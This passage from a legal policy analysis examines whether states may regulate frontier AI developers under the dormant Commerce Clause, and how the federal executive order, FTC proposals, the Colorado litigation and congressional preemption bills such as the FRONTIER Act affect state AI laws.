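4. The Constitution does not let one state impose its preferences on the others in this way.

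Frazier concludes that the federal government should regulate the development of frontier models and the states should regulate their use. a16z's *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* makes a similar case under the Pike test, arguing that state AI proposals impose costs elsewhere that far exceed their local benefits and leave developers few options. a16z and the American Innovators Network are interested parties. a16z's investments could gain value if courts struck down state rules, and *AIN Outlines Constitutional Guardrails to Protect Little Tech* presents the network's legal memo as a defence of small technology companies. Their lawyers are more cautious than these interests might suggest, and Arnold & Porter accepts that states are on fairly firm ground when they regulate AI developed, deployed or sold within their borders.

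The claim about a single training run is mostly right for the main run, in which the model learns from most of its data. If a state banned certain virology papers from training data, the San Francisco company could not easily train a version without them just for that state. But developers determine much of a model's behaviour after the main run, at lower cost. The company could adapt the finished model for one state, much as the German firm did for its assistant, or filter the model's answers there. It would have to test and maintain each version, which would become expensive if many states made different demands.

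The Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton*, an essay defending the states' position, argues that AI companies already adapt their products to the laws of different places. In the 1990s a federal court struck down a New York internet law because publishers could not tell which readers were in New York. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on certain pornography sites, and the essay cites this as a sign that judges now recognise how easily websites can treat users differently by location. But the Texas case was about free speech, and it concerned access to a finished service, so it helps the states defend rules on using AI more than rules on training it.

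Frazier also makes pork sound easier to separate than the producers claimed, saying that Proposition 12 did not compel them to change their whole production process. The producers alleged that the industry was so interconnected that farmers would have to comply even when most of the meat went to other states. Kavanaugh thought that sorting pigs by destination was "practically all but impossible". The producers lost anyway, and although a model's weights are probably harder to divide than a herd, that difference may not change the result.

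For the laws enacted so far, the weakest part of the argument is the claim that a state rule changes the model. California, New York and Illinois mainly require documents, incident reports and, in Illinois, audits. A developer can publish a framework describing what it already does without altering the model. Frazier was writing before New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, when the bill, as a16z's host described it, would also have required safeguards against an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Such a duty could well change or stop a model. The final act relies on the safeguards that the developer describes in its own framework. Publication may still affect training indirectly, since a company that must describe its tests has a reason to run better ones, but the Court tolerated that kind of indirect effect in the pork case.

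If a state did change how a company trained its model, people elsewhere would get the changed model too, unless the company left that state. The company could geofence the state, which means blocking users there based on their location, and sell the unchanged model everywhere else. Kavanaugh considered California's 13% share of the pork market too large for many producers to give up, and an AI company might feel the same way about its Californian customers. Gorsuch replied, for three justices, that this reasoning would give voters in small states more power over sales than voters in large ones. Frazier and Gorsuch both appeal to the equality of the states, but Frazier argues that California's size gives it no right to steer the nation, while Gorsuch argues that its size should not deprive it of the power to regulate its own shops.

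A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot leave New York's market, because anyone in Albany can download a copy. Arnold & Porter thinks Pike challenges now have the best chance where a company cannot leave the state's market, separate its production or pass on its costs, or where the burden falls disproportionately on consumers in other states. A free model with public weights could meet several of these conditions. The firm adds that a court might instead treat giving the model away as a preferred method of operation, which the doctrine does not protect.

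The legal conclusion that a state may not impose its preferences on outsiders is too broad after the pork case, though it is more plausible as a limit on direct regulation of conduct in other states. In *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy*, an essay in The Regulatory Review, Frazier draws the limit from several constitutional clauses besides the Commerce Clause and accepts that its foundations are unsettled. He also thinks state legislators tacitly admit overreach when they say they want to protect the whole country, but a law can protect New Yorkers and Texans at the same time. If a model helped somebody release a contagious pathogen in Texas, people in New York could die, and Arnold & Porter accepts that significant effects inside a state may justify rules on AI built outside it. However, the Pike test counts local benefits, so New York probably could not include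 lives saved in Texas when defending its law.

The single-model argument would be much stronger if states made conflicting demands. If one state required developers to remove dangerous biology from their training data and another required models to answer every lawful scientific question, no single model could satisfy both. The developer would be much like a trucker who had to change mudguards at the Illinois border. *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States*, from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, argues that AI is tied more closely to interstate commerce than older products were. Two conflicting training rules would strongly support that claim. The three frontier laws don't conflict in this way, since long passages of them are identical.

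### Publication, audits and approval before release

If Ohio adopted a frontier law and the San Francisco company sold subscriptions there, a court would very probably uphold a duty to publish a safety framework. The company could write one document for the whole country. The cost would be mostly staff time, far less than the hundreds of millions of dollars the pork producers said they would have to spend.

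Ohio's law would be at risk if it had no territorial limit. A laboratory in Toronto with no customers in Ohio could not avoid the duty by staying out of the market, and in the pork case Chief Justice Roberts and three colleagues objected to burdens on producers who did not wish to sell in California. Allon Kedem, the third lawyer on the a16z panel, notes that courts might save such a law by reading it as covering only products sold or used within the state. California's SB 53 may need this reading, because its main duties contain no territorial words. The Harvard Law Review essay's claim that existing state AI laws do not purport to regulate conduct wholly outside the state is therefore a little too strong. A company fighting a publication rule would probably do better with the First Amendment, which limits a government's power to compel speech.

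A yearly independent audit would involve Ohio more deeply in other states, because the auditor would examine files and question staff in San Francisco. Proposition 12 was similar in that California was drafting rules to let private bodies certify compliance. If Ohio made the audit a condition of selling in Ohio, a court would probably uphold it as an ordinary compliance cost. The burden would grow if many states each demanded an audit to a different standard, though one auditor's report might satisfy several of them. The law would be more open to challenge if it required the auditor to do the work in Ohio, because Arizona lost the cantaloupe case for making a grower do work in the state that it could do more efficiently elsewhere. If the auditor could order the company to retrain the model, the single-model argument would apply in full.

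A rule requiring approval before release would be the hardest to defend, and much depends on which releases Ohio forbids. If the ban covers only releases in Ohio, the state can rely on an old principle, repeated by the Supreme Court in the pork case, that a state may keep out products it fairly judges harmful to its people as long as it does not discriminate. The company could launch in the other 49 states and block users in Ohio until the state approved the system. Ohio would still have to show some real benefit under Pike, and a long delay without serious testing would weaken its case.

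If Ohio forbids the release of an AI system anywhere until its officials agree, its rule closely resembles the Illinois takeover law. In 1982 a majority of the Supreme Court held that the Illinois law failed under Pike, partly because of its "nationwide reach", though only a plurality found that it directly regulated transactions beyond the state's borders. The pork case did not overrule that decision, so Ohio would very likely lose.

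California would have a better argument against the San Francisco company, which makes its release decisions in California. But its order would delay the model nationwide, and Illinois lost in 1982 even though the takeover target was an Illinois corporation. The court-ordered pauses that Anthropic recommended in October could face the same objection if they stopped releases outside California. They would be easier to defend than requiring a permit for every model, because a judge would first need evidence that a particular model was dangerous.

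A disclosure rule can also work as an approval rule. Jay warned that some state laws and bills forbid a developer from marketing a model, even outside the state, until it has filed its paperwork. SB 53 comes close to this because its transparency report is due by the time of the sale to the German firm. Courts also tend to give states less leeway to burden foreign trade. Here the burden is slight, because the company needs nobody's permission and can publish the report on the day of the sale.

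### No ruling yet on a state AI law

No court appears to have decided whether a state AI law violates the dormant Commerce Clause or the related limits on a state's territorial power. Vanderbilt Law School's *HAL 9000 Among the Several States*, written after Congress declined to enact the moratorium on state AI laws in July 2025, suggested that the doctrine might still displace the laws Congress had chosen to protect. Later lawsuits have mostly drawn attention for other reasons. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) reports that xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, sued Colorado in April and that the Justice Department intervened two weeks later on equal protection grounds.

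xAI also sued Minnesota, over a ban on AI tools that create realistic nude images of real people. The law took effect on 1 August 2026 and carries penalties of $500,000 per violation. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a page on a site that tracks such cases, the company relies only on the First Amendment. On 4 September a federal judge refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. Minnesota can therefore enforce it while the case continues, as MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) reported.

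xAI has appealed to the Eighth Circuit, the court that struck down Minnesota's drug price law for reaching sales outside the state. Since xAI did not raise the Commerce Clause, the appeal is unlikely to settle how far Minnesota may regulate AI built elsewhere.

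## Federal executive action against state AI laws

Courts have been slow to rule on state AI laws, and President Trump has tried to act faster by executive order. On 11 December 2025, five months after Congress declined to enact a moratorium on these laws, he signed Executive Order 14365, which directs federal agencies to challenge or discourage them. The order does not void any state law, because a president has no power to do so.

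### What an executive order can do

The Supremacy Clause of the Constitution places the Constitution, federal statutes made under it, and treaties above state law. A federal agency's rules can also displace state law, but only if Congress has given the agency the power to make them. An executive order is mostly an instruction from the president to federal officials, and it binds anyone else only if a statute or the Constitution authorizes it. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled against President Truman's order to seize the country's steel mills because neither a statute nor the Constitution authorized it.

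No statute lets the president override state AI laws. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the executive order published in the Federal Register, cites only the president's general authority and directs officials to act "consistent with applicable law". Its stated objections are that state laws create a patchwork of 50 regimes, that some make companies build ideological bias into models, and that some regulate beyond state borders. To override any of these laws, the administration needs a court, Congress, or an agency with suitable powers of its own.

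| Federal body | Task | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | Set up a task force to challenge state laws | 10 January 2026 | Created on 9 January |
| Commerce Department | Publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws | 11 March | Still missing in late June |
| Commerce Department | Deny some broadband money to states on the list | 11 March | Still missing in late June |
| Federal Trade Commission | Explain when federal consumer law displaces state AI laws | 11 March | Proposal on 1 July |
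| Federal Communications Commission | Consider a national disclosure standard for AI models | 90 days after the list | Waits for the list |
| White House advisers | Recommend a statute to Congress | None | Framework on 20 March |

### The Justice Department's task force

The AI Litigation Task Force is the most direct of these tools because a federal court can stop a state from enforcing a law. The Justice Department memo that created it, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), puts the US attorney general or a designee in charge. It repeats the order's grounds for suing, which are that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, conflicts with existing federal regulations, or is otherwise unlawful. The second ground is weak for now because there are few federal AI regulations.

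The department appears to have filed in only two cases by late November 2026, both brought by xAI. In April, the department joined the company's suit against Colorado. The National Law Review describes this as the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law under the order, though the department's own announcement mentions neither the order nor the task force. In August, the department filed a statement of interest, which gives a court the government's views, in xAI's case against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create nude images of real people. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the department argued that the Minnesota law goes further than federal law and that heavy state rules could slow the industry, but took no side on whether to suspend the law. The judge refused to suspend the law and, according to AI Challenge Watch, did not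 discuss whether xAI was likely to win.

The Minnesota filing fits poorly with the White House's earlier promise not to target state laws that protect consumers and children. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes that promise and found no sign by mid-June that the administration had gone to court under the order. That finding is accurate only if one leaves out the Colorado intervention.

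### The missing list and the broadband money

The Commerce Department's list would not invalidate any state laws. Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* explains that state laws stay enforceable until the government sues and a court grants an injunction, which could take months or years. But the list would suggest targets for lawsuits, determine which states lose money and start the Federal Communications Commission's 90-day period.

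Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported in April that the March deadlines had passed without results. In June, the Washington Legal Foundation found that the Commerce Department had still not published the list or its notice on broadband money. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), an overview from late November, names the order, the White House framework and the Federal Trade Commission's proposal as the main federal attempts to override state AI laws, and does not mention a list.

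The money comes from the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment (BEAD) programme, which Congress created in 2021 with about $42 billion to bring fast internet to places that lack it. The order applies to the "non-deployment" funds, which states can spend on purposes other than building networks. Congress may attach conditions to grants, but an agency can add only those that Congress allows. The Supreme Court also expects a condition to relate to the purpose of the grant. The order seems to have been written with this problem in mind, because it requires Commerce to explain how fragmented AI rules threaten broadband projects. That connection seems weak, since a state's rules on AI safety reports have little to do with building rural broadband networks.

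Other agencies must consider similar conditions on their own discretionary grants. A state that already has an AI law could keep such a grant by agreeing not to enforce the law while it receives the money.

The threat to withhold money has had some effect, though nobody seems to have carried it out. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) reports that the threat led Virginia's lawmakers to hold back on AI legislation in 2026, and that the administration also directly pressured Republican allies in Florida and Utah. The threat did little nationally. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit whose members include companies and academics, told the Associated Press that legislators had introduced more AI bills than in 2025. Mary Edly-Allen, the sponsor of the Illinois frontier law, answered the threat by saying "we're pretty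 independent", and her bill passed almost unanimously.

### The Federal Trade Commission's theory of deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. On 1 July 2026 it voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement about AI companies that secretly distort their models' outputs. In late November the statement was still a proposal.

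Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains the argument that federal law overrides state laws that push companies to deceive customers about their AI's accuracy. Some states hold companies liable for disparate impact, which means worse results for a protected group even if nobody intended them. To avoid liability, a company may steer its model away from its most accurate output. Under this argument, the company deceives customers if they do not know this, and a state law that pushes companies into such deception is "impliedly preempted", even though Congress never mentioned preemption. Ordinary errors do not count as deception because they come from technical limits, not from a decision to mislead.

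Suppose a Denver bank buys a model that scores loan applicants, and the developer has adjusted the scores so that approval rates for two racial groups are closer together. If the bank expected the scores that best predict repayment, the FTC could accuse the developer of deception. But the FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) accepts that a company may avoid deception by being truthful about its model's aims. The developer could therefore comply with both state law and Section 5 by telling the bank about the adjustment. Courts find implied preemption mainly where a company cannot comply with both federal and state law or where the state law obstructs what Congress wanted. Complying with both seems possible here, and obstruction would be hard to show because Section 5 has existed alongside state consumer and civil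 rights laws for decades.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy and civil liberties group in Washington, asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal. One of the two main objections in its *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center to the Federal Trade Commission* (2026) is that an agency cannot preempt state law with a policy statement, and that the administration is trying to get around Congress. EPIC is right that a policy statement cannot preempt state law by itself, since it only announces how an agency reads the law and does not bind a court. However, the FTC could reply that the statement merely describes the effect of Section 5, which is a statute.

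EPIC's second objection is a better answer to that reply. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, and EPIC argues that reasonable consumers expect companies to obey state law. EPIC adds that discrimination by an algorithm may be an unfair practice under Section 5. It cites the FTC's case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose facial recognition system particularly harmed Black, Asian, Latino and women customers.

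The digital rights group EFF (2026) and its allies object that the policy would violate the First Amendment by making the FTC the judge of which AI outputs are accurate enough. They also warn that the policy's vagueness would let officials put informal pressure on developers. Such pressure may be the policy's most realistic effect. A company that fears both a state penalty and a federal investigation might settle with whichever authority seems more likely to act, without a court ruling on preemption.

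### How Colorado's law changed

Colorado's 2024 AI act, SB24-205, is the only state law the order singles out, and the FTC also used Colorado as its example. The act covered AI systems for decisions such as hiring, mortgage lending and student admissions. Developers of these systems and organisations that used them had to make disclosures, report problems and take steps to prevent "algorithmic discrimination". The act exempted systems designed to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. It never took effect, because the legislature postponed its start to 30 June 2026.

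xAI sued on 9 April, arguing that the anti-discrimination provisions would make developers rework their models' outputs to match viewpoints that the state preferred. On 24 April the Justice Department (2026) announced that it was joining the case under the Equal Protection Clause, which limits a state's power to treat people differently by race or sex. It made two arguments: that companies would have to discriminate in order to prevent unintended disparate impact, and that the act permitted discrimination in favour of diversity. The second was probably stronger, because courts scrutinise racial preferences strictly even when they are meant to help a disadvantaged group.

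Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, joined xAI in asking the court to suspend the case instead of defending the act, and a magistrate judge agreed on 27 April. The *Minute Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, 2026) bars Weiser from investigating or penalising any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI does not have to make that request until 28 days after the state adopts final rules. The ban on enforcement also covers any replacement law passed in the same session and, as worded, protects every company, not just xAI.

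Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026), a Chinese-language news report, describes its main duties. Developers must tell their business customers what a system is for, its known limits and what kinds of data it was trained on. An organisation that uses a system in an important decision about somebody, such as a loan or a job, must tell the person beforehand. If the decision goes against the person, the organisation has 30 days to explain it in plain language and say how to ask for human review. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and until 2030 a company normally gets 60 days to fix a violation first.

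Commentators disagree about how much Colorado gave up. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) presents the new law as a shift in focus from the technology to its results. EPIC objected that the law removes many important safety and testing requirements. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) calls it narrower than the old act but still significant for the systems it covers. The new law is also harder to challenge under the FTC's theory, because a company can send a notice or arrange a human review without changing what its model produces.

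The case is still open. Colorado held a hearing on its draft rules on 26 October, and the US Chamber of Commerce complained that the final version would arrive only shortly before the law takes effect. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) sets out the Chamber's request for at least a year to comply. If the state adopted the rules on 15 December, xAI would have until 12 January to ask for an injunction. The law would already be in force by then, but the attorney general could not enforce it until two weeks after the court's ruling and could never penalise earlier violations.

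### Law or pressure in Colorado

The lawsuits may have persuaded Colorado that its old act was too risky to defend, although no court forced the state to change it. Cole reports in *Trump’s DOJ joins xAI suit against Colorado AI law* that Weiser agreed to the freeze the same afternoon the Justice Department moved to join the case. Polis signed the replacement five weeks after xAI sued. The new law relies on notices and explanations instead of the broad duty to prevent discrimination that both challengers had attacked.

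But Colorado's leaders had doubts about the act long before anybody sued. Polis expressed reservations when he signed it in 2024, and the legislature postponed it in August 2025. Technology companies lobbied against it throughout. The executive order came after these events, so it cannot explain them.

Colorado's legislative calendar also helps explain the timing of the replacement. The session ends in May and the old act was due to start on 30 June, so legislators had to act that spring or let it take effect. The April court order already mentioned replacement legislation, which suggests that both sides expected a rewrite. Colorado would probably have narrowed its law even without the Justice Department's involvement. The lawsuit explains the freeze on enforcement better than it explains the replacement, though it may have strengthened the legislators who wanted deeper cuts.

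### No federal action yet against the frontier laws

No federal agency appears to have used any of these tools against the frontier AI laws of California, New York or Illinois. The Justice Department's two known filings concern other states. The FTC's theory hardly fits laws that require a developer to publish documents and report incidents, because a developer can do both without changing its model's answers.

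The Commerce list could be more of a threat. The order directs the department to identify laws that compel AI companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, and disclosure is the main thing the frontier laws require. S&P Global Market Intelligence reported in March that the list would guide the Justice Department's task force, so a frontier law that appeared on it could face a federal lawsuit. A national disclosure standard from the Federal Communications Commission would affect the three laws most directly, since it would cover the same subject and override conflicting state rules. But under the order, work on the standard is to begin after Commerce publishes its list, which it had not done by June. The commission's powers also come from communications statutes, which cover areas such as telephone and broadcasting, and it is doubtful that those powers extend to AI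 developers' safety reports.

The states have not waited to find out. New York and Illinois both enacted their frontier laws after the president signed the order.

The White House lacks the power to preempt state AI laws itself, so it has also asked Congress to act. Its legislative framework of 20 March 2026 called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would preempt state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy, and for federal legislation on children, intellectual property and free speech. EPIC called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". The executive order had told the framework's drafters not to preempt lawful state rules on child safety, data centres (apart from general permitting reforms) and state government purchasing. Virginia could therefore keep most of its control over data centres. The order did not exempt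 state laws on catastrophic risk, though it let the drafters add other exceptions.

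## Bills in Congress that would replace state frontier laws or set a minimum

Congress, unlike the president, can override state AI laws. On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on those laws from a budget bill. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that the moratorium would have displaced every state law aimed specifically at AI and put essentially nothing in their place.

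The bills written since then would impose federal duties on developers in exchange, but they differ in how much they limit state law. Under ceiling preemption, states may not add further or stricter duties in the field the federal law covers. Under floor preemption, the federal law sets a minimum, and stricter state laws remain in force. Between June and November 2026, the main House bill changed from a broad ceiling to a narrow one, and its leading Democratic sponsor then proposed a floor.

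### A three-year ban on state rules about development

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft in June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* describes a 269-page text covering model safety, education and jobs. The draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. In the draft, development meant what a developer does before deployment, including training, fine-tuning and deciding whether the model meets the safety thresholds for release. The draft exempted both generally applicable laws and rules on what happens after deployment.

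People disagreed about which state laws the draft would displace. The *Frequently Asked Questions* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office used "federalize" for the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, whose duties would become national. It used "preempt" for California's rule that developers publish summaries of their training data, and for part of the state's law on watermarking AI-generated media. Roll Call pointed out that the draft itself made no such distinction. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* said the draft would not override laws like the one in Illinois, which is hard to reconcile with the draft's wording.

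Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, thinks the ban would have reached well beyond the frontier laws. No earlier federal statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating" to displace state law. A court could apply the phrase only to state laws that mention AI development, or to any state law that controls development in practice. Bullock expects the second reading because courts have read similar phrases that way to stop states from escaping preemption through clever drafting. On that reading, the draft would almost certainly have displaced Colorado's new law on automated decisions and the Texas ban on developing AI intended to produce child sexual abuse material. It might also have displaced child safety rules for chatbots, such as Idaho's, if companies could comply only by retraining a model.

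### Three subjects in the FRONTIER Act

The sponsors revised the draft during seven weeks of comments and narrowed its preemption, according to a press release on Capitol Releases. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, announced the revised bill on 23 July. Section 9 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, bars state and local laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers manage that risk, and incident reporting. The earlier draft barred state rules on development as such.

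States could still regulate organisations and people who use AI, protect minors, set rules for their own purchases, and enforce general laws that do not target AI developers. The Colorado and Texas laws and California's rule on training data summaries would probably survive, because none of them is about catastrophic risk. California's whistleblower protections also seem safe, since protecting an employee from retaliation falls outside all three areas. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office names the three frontier laws as the intended targets.

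The word "new" in the clause is ambiguous. If it means duties that a state creates after Congress acts, all three frontier laws that section 9 targets would survive. But section 9 says that states may not "adopt or enforce" such laws, which suggests that the sponsors wanted to stop existing ones too, and a court would probably agree. If "new" means duties beyond the federal ones, a state might still be able to enforce a rule that matches federal law. The Supreme Court has allowed this for medical devices, where a federal statute bars state requirements "different from, or in addition to" its own.

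The part on incident reporting applies to "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", with no minimum size for the model or the harm. If Ohio ordered developers to report every case in which their model gave a wrong dose in a patient's summary, Section 9 would seem to bar the order, although the federal reporting duty does not cover such errors. Ohio could still require the hospital to report them, because the hospital only uses the model. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that wants stronger AI safeguards, warned of this kind of problem in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. A court might read the provision more narrowly because its heading refers to "frontier AI".

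The same wording creates an oversight gap for capable models trained with less than 10^26 operations. As Kaplan wrote in Anthropic's disclosure of 4 December, these include most of the Claude models the company released in 2026. If somebody stole the weights of such a model, the federal law would not require the developer to report the theft, and section 9 would seem to stop states from requiring it. The Commerce Department could not close this gap by regulation, because the bill lets it raise the compute threshold but not lower it.

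The bill could also leave a gap because Section 9 has no separate start date and would take effect as soon as the bill became law, while several federal duties start later. If the president signed the bill on 1 March 2027, California would immediately lose the power to enforce its rules on safety frameworks, but developers would have until 1 March 2028 to publish the frameworks required by federal law. The Commerce Department would have until late August 2027 to open a channel for incident reports. ARI makes a similar complaint about the private organisations that would review the largest developers, since it expects that market to take years to set up. It also objects that the preemption never expires, as the sponsors narrowed the ban but dropped its three-year limit.

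### The November proposals for a floor

On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that calls for "floor preemption". Broadband Breakfast reported ten days later that the bill would override weaker state laws but let more protective ones stand. Trahan had not released the full text by then, and it remained unclear who would decide whether a state law is more protective. If the bill does not settle this, judges will have to decide when a developer sues. A definition of "more protective" would help. Federal health privacy rules let "more stringent" state laws stand and define that term.

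Three other House members released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on the same day. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes mandatory safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency powers over dangerous models. Jacobs, a California Democrat, called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling". Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, stressed that it would leave room for her state to set its own safeguards. The sponsors are still seeking comments before they finish the text.

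### Illinois's annual audit under each proposal

If Congress passed one of these proposals in early 2027, the yearly audit that Illinois plans to start in 2028 would fare as follows.

| Proposal | The Illinois audit | Federal counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft (June) | Very likely lapses until early 2030 | Review by a licensed organisation twice a year |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Probably lapses for good | Yearly compliance audit, plus a licensed reviewer for the largest developers |
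| Trahan's revision (November) | Stands if it is "more protective" | Depends on the full text |
| SAFE AI Act outline (November) | Should stand | An outside check, with details to come |

The June draft would probably have displaced the Illinois audit because the draft counted testing a model and deciding to release it as development. The auditor has to check, among other things, whether a developer followed its own framework in those steps. Illinois could have tried to keep the part of the audit that covers conduct after release, but the parts would have been hard to separate.

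A preempted law stays on the books unless the legislature repeals it, so Illinois could have started enforcing its audit requirement again after three years. Roll Call reports that the federal centre in charge of the licensed reviewers would have lost its authority at the same time. Congress would then have had to renew the federal system or let the states resume theirs.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Illinois audit would probably lapse permanently, but much of its content would become federal law. The federal audit would also be yearly, and the bill would forbid financial ties between auditor and developer and give the auditor unredacted documents. A developer would have to hire its first auditor within a year of the bill becoming law, which is about when the Illinois duty would have begun.

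The two audit requirements cover different companies. The Illinois requirement applies to companies with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The FRONTIER Act's would apply to companies that had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. A frontier developer with revenue of $700 million last year and AI spending of $900 million over three years would need an audit under Illinois law but not under the federal bill. A start-up with total revenue of $100 million and AI spending of $3 billion over three years would need one only under the federal bill.

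The San Francisco company, which had $2 billion in revenue last year, would probably need the federal compliance audit, which checks whether a developer follows its own framework. It would probably not need the stricter review, in which a licensed organisation judges whether a developer's safeguards are good enough. That review applies only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The June draft would have required it of every developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Section 9 would prevent Illinois from requiring such a review of companies that the federal law leaves out.

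A federal minimum would require a court to compare the July bill with the Illinois act. The Illinois audit is slightly wider because it also covers compliance with the state's transparency rules, but the July bill has heavier penalties, at up to $1 million for each day of a violation. A judge who compared the whole laws might therefore reach a different answer from one who compared only the audits. If both audit requirements applied, one auditor could probably write a report that satisfied both.

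### A state ban on releasing an unsafe model

A state might go further than audits and forbid the release of a dangerous model. Suppose an Ohio law barred developers from releasing any frontier model there that poses an unreasonable risk of mass casualties, and let the attorney general sue violators.

Ohio's ban looks like a rule on deployment, which the June draft left to the states. But a developer could obey it only by testing the model and deciding before release whether it was safe enough, and the draft treated both as development. Bullock points to *National Meat Association v. Harris*, a 2012 case about California's ban on selling meat from pigs that could not walk. Federal law stopped states from adding their own rules for slaughterhouses, and the Supreme Court struck down the sales ban because it in effect regulated slaughterhouses. Ohio's ban would probably have failed for the same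 reason. California won the later pork case because the producers had no federal statute to invoke and relied only on the Constitution.

Ohio has a better chance under section 9 of the FRONTIER Act. A ban on unsafe releases seems to fall outside the three areas where the section bars state rules, because it does not require a developer to disclose anything, undergo an audit or report an incident. A developer would point out that the bill protects state rules for AI users only if they impose no obligations on developers over "model development, training, evaluation, or release", but that condition limits an exception and does not add a fourth area where state rules are barred.

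The developer could also argue that Ohio's law obstructs what Congress wanted. The bill lets the developer decide whether to release a model, subject to emergency orders from the Commerce Secretary, and a state ban would remove part of that choice. ARI reads the bill the same way and criticises it for trusting companies that have a strong incentive to release risky systems.

Even if the ban survived, Ohio would have trouble enforcing it. The state could not turn it into a permit system, because section 9 bars any catastrophic-risk requirement to get certification, registration or other approval for release. Ohio also could not order the developer to hand over its test results or to pay for an outside evaluation. The attorney general could sue, but would have to learn about the danger from federal reports, an employee or the harm itself. If the federal law only set a minimum, Ohio could add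 its own disclosure duties to the ban, within the constitutional limits on laws that reach beyond its borders.

### State attorneys general as federal enforcers

The FRONTIER Act would take power from state legislatures but offer some to state attorneys general. Those who opted in would receive developers' incident reports, summaries of risk from internal use, and redacted audit reports. They could sue a developer that broke the federal rules for an injunction or a penalty. A transparency report published 60 days late could cost a developer up to $60 million, because each day counts as a separate violation.

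The bill does not require a state to have its own frontier law before its attorney general can enforce the federal duties. Ohio's attorney general could therefore opt in and sue the San Francisco company over a missing report, though perhaps in a California court. California's attorney general could keep enforcing duties much like those in SB 53, but the state's legislature could no longer strengthen them.

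A federal lawsuit could halt a state's case. Suppose Ohio sues the company over a missing transparency report and a late incident report. Ohio must normally send the US attorney general a copy of the complaint before filing it. A month after Ohio sues, the US attorney general files a separate suit over the transparency report alone. Ohio's claim about that report must stop while the federal case continues, but its claim about the incident report can go ahead. If the court dismisses the federal case without a binding decision on the merits, Ohio can resume its claim about the transparency report. If the federal suit had come first, Ohio could not have sued over the same violation while that suit was pending.

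Trahan's office presented joint enforcement in the June draft as a way to ensure that "the federal government isn't a single point of failure". States can act alone if federal officials do nothing. But the arrangement offers less protection if federal officials sue and settle for a small sum, because a settlement entered as a final judgment would probably end the state's claim too, and the bill gives the state no right to object to the terms.

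States would also depend on federal officials to set up the opt-in. Attorneys general would opt in under Commerce Department regulations, but under the bill the department only "may" write them and has no deadline. An administration that disliked state enforcement could delay it by not writing the regulations.

### The case for one rulebook

Obernolte and Trahan argued for national rules in a joint op-ed quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), writing that the most advanced systems are "built in one state and used in all 50" and that protections should not depend on a person's zip code. When Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, he said it would give developers "clear rules of the road", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

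The zip code argument supports a national law, but does not show that the law must bar states from setting stricter rules. A federal minimum would also protect people in Ohio, and Illinois could still do more. Supporters of barring stricter state rules therefore need a separate argument that the burden of differing state laws outweighs the benefit of the extra protection.

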